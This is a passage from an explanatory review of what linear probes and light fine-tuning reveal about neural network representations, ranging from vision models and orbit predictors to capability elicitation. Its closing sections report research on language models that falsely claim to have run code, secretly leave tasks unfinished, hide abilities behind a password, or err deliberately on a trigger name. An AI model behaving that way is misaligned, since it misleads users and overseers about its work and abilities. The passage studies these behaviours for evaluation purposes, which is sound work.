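Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, which compares the similarities among all the inputs at once, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

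Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the best match over many layers can remove the trend in CKA, so convergence of the overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

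Neither side of this debate directly tests whether networks recover the underlying variables. In Mohan and colleagues' vision transformers, orientation stayed readable even in layers where it correlated less with the distances between representations. Two networks could likewise encode the same variables at different scales and so differ in which pictures they place close together. A better test would fit a linear map from one representation to the other and check it on new pictures. The upward trend in SVCCA, a measure that largely ignores such differences in scale, also disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' calibration. This is some evidence against the kind of growing agreement the theorem predicts, but it doesn't rule out a constant level of agreement.

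### What the three explanations predict

All three explanations could be partly true of the same network. The table shows what each predicts on its own about how well a linear probe can read a variable.

Testing whether random position is easier to read from a trained network than from an untrained one can separate the second explanation from the third, because only the second predicts an improvement. The same test on size can't separate them because both predict an improvement. Relabeling the same pictures with more categories would also help. The third explanation predicts that more variables will become readable, but if the second is right and varied data alone is responsible, the new labels should make no difference because the pictures haven't changed.

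| | Nothing removes the variable | Gradient descent and varied data strengthen it | The task requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable (size) | As readable as before training | More readable than before training | Readable, including differences within a category, if the labels leave some uncertainty |
| Subclass variable (breed) | As readable as before training | More readable, especially if recognising the category takes similar computation | Readable if the breeds differ in variables that also separate the categories |
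| Label-independent variable (random position) | As readable as before training | More readable than before training | No prediction |
| Untrained network | Scores as well as the trained one | Scores lower | Scores lower for variables that the labels depend on |
| More classes, same pictures | No effect | Little effect | More variables readable, up to one fewer than the number of classes |
| More variation in the variable, same classes | No effect | More readable | No effect unless the variation changes how the labels depend on the variable |

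## Predicting which variables and abilities a trained model contains

A probe score is easy to explain after the fact, because at least one of the three explanations will fit almost any result. If researchers write down what they expect before they fit the probe, the result can prove them wrong.

### What a forecast depends on

A network can encode a variable only if its input contains evidence of that variable, so researchers should first check the input, then how the variable relates to the label. If the variable helps to predict the label even when the rest of the input is known, a well-trained network should encode it. If it is independent of the label, we should expect the trained network to carry little more information about it than an untrained one, unless finding the variable takes much the same computation as the labelled task.

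More varied training data should raise the forecast, at least for the middle layers, and so should a larger and more varied set of labels. The layer, the loss and the length of training mostly affect how much information survives near the output. If a network has few classes, a squared-error loss or very long training, the forecast should be much lower for the last layer than for the middle ones.

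Pretraining can outweigh all of these. Race was as readable from a network trained on ImageNet objects as from one trained on chest disease. Later training may remove little of what the network already encodes. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a language model with a small learning rate barely changed its existing capabilities, and that further training could revive capabilities that seemed lost. If the pretrained network is available, its probe score is therefore the best starting point for a forecast.

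### A forecast for surgical videos

Suppose a hospital group has 2,000 recordings of keyhole operations, 250 for each of eight procedures. Researchers take a video transformer pretrained on Kinetics action labels and train it to name the procedure. They want to know whether the model also encodes the operation's success, defined as no complications within 30 days. Four of the procedures succeed 95% of the time and the other four 85%, so there are 200 failures.

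The recordings contain only some of the information needed to predict the outcomes. They may show a damaged duct, but not an infection that develops a week later. The researchers could get a rough idea of how much is visible by asking experienced surgeons to predict the outcomes from the recordings. The surgeons' accuracy wouldn't be a strict limit on the model's, because models can detect things that experts can't, as the studies of race in X-rays showed.

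Success is a subclass variable here, like the outcome of the throw in the bowling study. The procedure partly predicts it. The four riskier procedures account for 75% of the failures but only 47% of the successes, so scoring each operation by its procedure alone gives an AUROC of 0.64. The forecast should therefore concern comparisons within a procedure, as with the chest tubes.

The result will probably be modest. The network can identify a procedure from the organs and instruments, which appear in most frames, whereas detecting a failure may depend on a few seconds of bleeding, so the two tasks share little computation. Whether a procedure succeeds also hardly affects which procedure its recording resembles, so the classification theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will recover the outcome. Failures don't all look alike, either. However, the pretrained network may respond to sudden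 movements, which could be more common when something goes wrong.

| Measurement | Forecast | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within a procedure, best layer | 0.60 to 0.70 | Below 0.55 or above 0.75 |
| Gain over the pretrained network | Less than 0.03 | 0.08 or more |
| Last layer compared with best layer | At least 0.03 lower | No difference |
| AUROC of a new head trained on 50 operations | Below 0.60 | 0.65 or more |
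| Effect on the named procedure of patching the success direction | No larger than for random directions | Clearly larger |

The numbers are judgements, not calculations. The fourth is low because 50 operations would include only about five failures.

To test the forecast, the researchers should fit the probe to operations from some hospitals and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by recognising a surgeon or a camera. Operations that go wrong tend to run long, so the clips should all be the same length. If the test set has only 40 failures and 360 successes, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is too wide to check most of the table. Fitting several probes and testing each on different hospitals, so that every operation is used as a test case, would reduce the margin to about 0.04.

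A failed forecast can be informative. If surgical training raised the AUROC by 0.10, the researchers might look for a link they had missed between success and the label. For instance, surgeons may switch procedures when they run into trouble.

The researchers should also train the classifier more than once. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes language models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models are more likely to succeed. If classifiers behave similarly, a forecast for a single training run can be wrong even when its reasoning is right.

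### What a readable variable lacks

Even if the forecast is correct, the classifier will be far from able to judge operations, partly because its precision will be low. With an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold that catches about 60% of failures will also flag about 30% of successes. Among 1,000 operations with 100 failures, that means about 60 correct alarms and 270 false ones.

The model also needs a way to output the information, and someone needs a way to elicit it. The surgical classifier, like the animal classifier, can output only its category names, so researchers would have to add a new head. With a language model, the right prompt might be enough.

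An October 2026 study of robot planning, *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki), shows that a variable's precision and its place on the path to the output do not always go together. In the systems studied, an encoder turns a camera image into a representation, and a predictor estimates how a series of movements would change that representation. The planner tries hundreds of possible series and chooses the one whose predicted representation is closest to that of a picture of the goal. In a cube-stacking task, an attempt succeeded if the robot's hand ended within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm of its own.

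Giving a model a variable as input does not ensure that the model keeps it accurately. A linear probe on LeWM, a model trained from scratch, located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm. Other systems used frozen image encoders and gave the predictor the hand's position as an extra input, but Hara and Suzuki report that these systems didn't retain the position to within 2 cm either.

Their measurements only partly support this. The errors they give for two versions of the DINOv2 encoder, 3.10 and 2.10 cm, come from the image features alone, without the extra input. For another encoder, V-JEPA 2, they also measured the error in the predicted representation, which does use that input, and found 1.18 cm. The success rates are better evidence. Training the DINOv2 systems to make the hand's position linearly readable raised success by 7.1 points with the smaller encoder and 3.6 with the larger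 one, so the original systems had evidently not made full use of the position they were given.

But greater precision did not always raise the success rate. The same training reduced LeWM's error from 3.15 to 0.14 cm, but its success rate went from 30.1% to 28.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot did better when it only had to move its hand and worse when it also had to carry a cube. With V-JEPA 2, the error fell from 1.18 to 0.58 cm and the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%.

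One possible reason is that a probe can amplify small differences but the planner can't. Suppose each centimetre of hand error changes the representation by 0.1, and each centimetre of cube error changes it by 1 in a different direction. A hand that is 5 cm off then adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared distance from the goal, while a cube that is 1 cm off adds 1. The planner will choose the hand error over the cube error, even though 5 cm is outside the tolerance for the hand and 1 cm is well within the tolerance for the cube. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hara and Suzuki gave the hand more weight in the distance for V-JEPA 2 and the success rate did not recover.

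Training LeWM on the positions of both the hand and the cubes raised success by 5 points. Across five such models with different weights and random starts, the gain ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

In the study, adding a label also changed how accurately the probe could read other variables. Training on the hand's position reduced the probe's error for the cube that the hand carries from 1.82 to 1.05 cm. For the other cube, which the hand never touches, the error rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm. Forecasts of readability should therefore be raised for variables that change along with a new label and may need to be lowered for the rest.

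### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

If a task requires its underlying variables, a model that predicts almost perfectly should have recovered them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a transformer trained to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Newton's laws explain these orbits by the force between each planet and its sun, which is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force and then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search found the correct law when they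 replaced the transformer with a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so a model can predict orbits without encoding it. This made the test harder, but it can't explain all of the failure, since three of the five formulas didn't include the distance.

Vafa and colleagues ran a more general test on models that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They assigned each board position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tuned the models on a few examples and looked at their predictions for other games. A model that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored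 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer that had not been trained on Othello before the test scored 0.71 and 0.84.

They suggest that the models keep only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the incorrect board allowed the same moves as the real one. This agrees with the basic logic of the third explanation, that the task requires only the distinctions that affect the correct output.

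Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a model without accurate positions can hardly compute the force on a planet.

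They then trained transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the models would learn to correct small errors. When a model could see only the last two positions, a linear probe read the force with an R² of about 0.999. We can see why from the approximate formula for the next position:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet that moves from 0.90 to 1.00 along one axis in one time step would reach 1.10 in the next if no force acted on it. If it reaches 1.06 instead, the difference is −0.04, and with a time step of 0.2 the acceleration is −0.04 / 0.2² = −1. A model given only two positions needs this acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, to predict the next position accurately.

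A model given 100 positions could instead work out the shape of the whole ellipse and continue along it. For this model, the probe's R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions and 0.9 for the force. It also made the more accurate long-range predictions. Even when a task requires some underlying variables, more than one set may be sufficient, and the architecture can determine which set the model learns.

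Liu and colleagues' reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also used linear probes instead of the fine-tuning test, and a model could pass a linear-probe test but fail the fine-tuning one.

Liu and colleagues also offer a formula for how readable a coordinate becomes when a model has to learn it from bins. In small models trained on simple waves, they found

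1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same R². But with the 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens of the original orbit model, the formula gives an R² that is almost exactly 1, not 0.86. The planetary data were more complex, and Liu and colleagues found that improvement slowed in larger experiments. Formulas like this one are safest within the range of the data used to fit them.

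### Good outputs from disordered networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) go further in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, arguing that a network can produce perfect outputs from a badly organised representation. They studied small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws a single picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of random variations. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture and new random weights to draw the same skull.

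The Picbreeder network and the trained network produced skulls that looked identical. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute the same regularity, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

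They suspect that large models have the same problem. For example, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but point out that correct answers don't prove the underlying disorder has gone.

The skull example is weak evidence about classifiers, because a network trained to draw one picture never has to generalise to new ones, and nothing in its training favoured a reusable solution. The Picbreeder network, by contrast, came from a process that favoured networks whose random variations people liked. A variable can also still be read from a disordered representation, since a linear probe can combine information from many entangled units.

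In a later study, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if they have the right depth and connections. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained what was left. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Some weights passed this test in networks pruned this way, but none did in networks of the same size pruned by three standard methods. The right depth differed from picture to picture, which supports Kumar and colleagues' view that ordinary training usually misses such solutions.

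Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the effect on later learning. Consider two networks that both compute the absolute value of x:

k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)] and a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

with k, a and b all equal to 1. If we train both on positive numbers only, until the slope doubles, the first gives 6 for an input of −3 and the second still gives 3. The original outputs were identical, so they couldn't have told us how each network would respond to new training.

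Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one part of their input range, alternating between a variation of the original pattern and the original itself. Orderly networks preserved the original pattern in the rest of the range much better than disordered ones. This advantage depended on the new pattern suiting the network's organisation, and most of the orderly networks were designed by hand or came from Picbreeder. The result is another reason to run a transfer test as well as a probe on a trained classifier.

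### Light fine-tuning as a test of what is within reach

People who evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar problem. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test didn't elicit it, and its training labels don't settle which. Sevetlidis points out that a model's predictions reveal more than its loss, and its representation reveals more still. For example, the training labels of Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier would suggest only that it can tell men from women, but its features also help to identify individuals.

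A small amount of fine-tuning can help to tell an ability that is almost present from one that is absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model has to learn from n training examples:

excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example just before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

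Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first reaches 0.1 bits after a single example, so its losses total 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, and its excess description length is 10.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 0.55 bits per example, so its excess description length is 55 − 10 = 45 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it. Learning the answer format may also account for a few bits.

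Experiments with language models show the same contrast. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example sometimes brought out much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

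Too much fine-tuning hides the difference between behaviours a model already had and behaviours it learns from the fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained language models on examples of unwanted behaviour while updating only some of the small set of weights they had added for fine-tuning. One model, Qwen3.6, was already known to falsely claim it had run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. When they trained 5% of the added weights, this behaviour reached 64% of its level when they trained all of them, while two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. When they trained all the added weights, the model showed all three behaviours.

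The method did not work for every behaviour. A model that secretly left tasks unfinished learned to do so openly about as slowly as the other models. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other approaches in a realistic audit. Evaluators also need control behaviours to tell whether a model learned quickly because it already had the ability or because the task was easy.

Researchers could use the same design with the surgical classifier. They would train a small new head on 50, 100 and 200 operations and plot how quickly it learned to detect failures. For comparison, they would repeat this with the pretrained network, an untrained network, and success labels shuffled within each procedure. If the classifier learned no faster than the pretrained network, surgical training would have contributed little.

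Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, prompting with examples worked fairly well, and steering the activations was not effective. Failing to bring out an ability by steering is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

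Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two ways developers estimate the most a model could do. They can prompt a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or fine-tune the model for the particular task. Either estimate can be too low. A disordered network that contains the relevant information may still learn slowly from a small dataset, and more data or a better method might then succeed.

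### Knowledge that a model does not report

It is sometimes hard to get a model to report what it has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues set out this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they distinguished a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, from a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

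Suppose the hospitals don't want to wait 30 days for outcomes, so they ask surgeons to watch the recordings and judge whether each operation succeeded. A new head trained on these judgements could learn to predict the real outcome (a direct translator) or the surgeon's opinion (a human simulator). If the surgeons are always right, both fit the labels equally well. If the surgeons are wrong 5% of the time, a perfect simulator matches every label while a perfect translator matches only 95%, so training favours the simulator. The two disagree when, for example, tissue hides a leak from the surgeon but the network detects it from a slight change in colour.

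The researchers could compare the two on recordings where the later outcome contradicted the surgeon, because the outcome eventually became known. When people can never check the answer, they have no such recordings, and a probe trained on human labels may also be a human simulator.

Some evidence suggests that models hold correct information that their outputs contradict. Chereddy describes work by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined models trained to suppress certain topics. Several techniques drew out facts about those topics without using any related data, so the facts must have come from the models. Some of the most successful techniques seemed to work by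 making it harder for the models to hide information, not by encouraging honesty.

Deliberately planted secrets may be easier to find than others. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acquired their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that arise over long and complicated training may be spread more widely through a network, and methods that find planted secrets might miss them.
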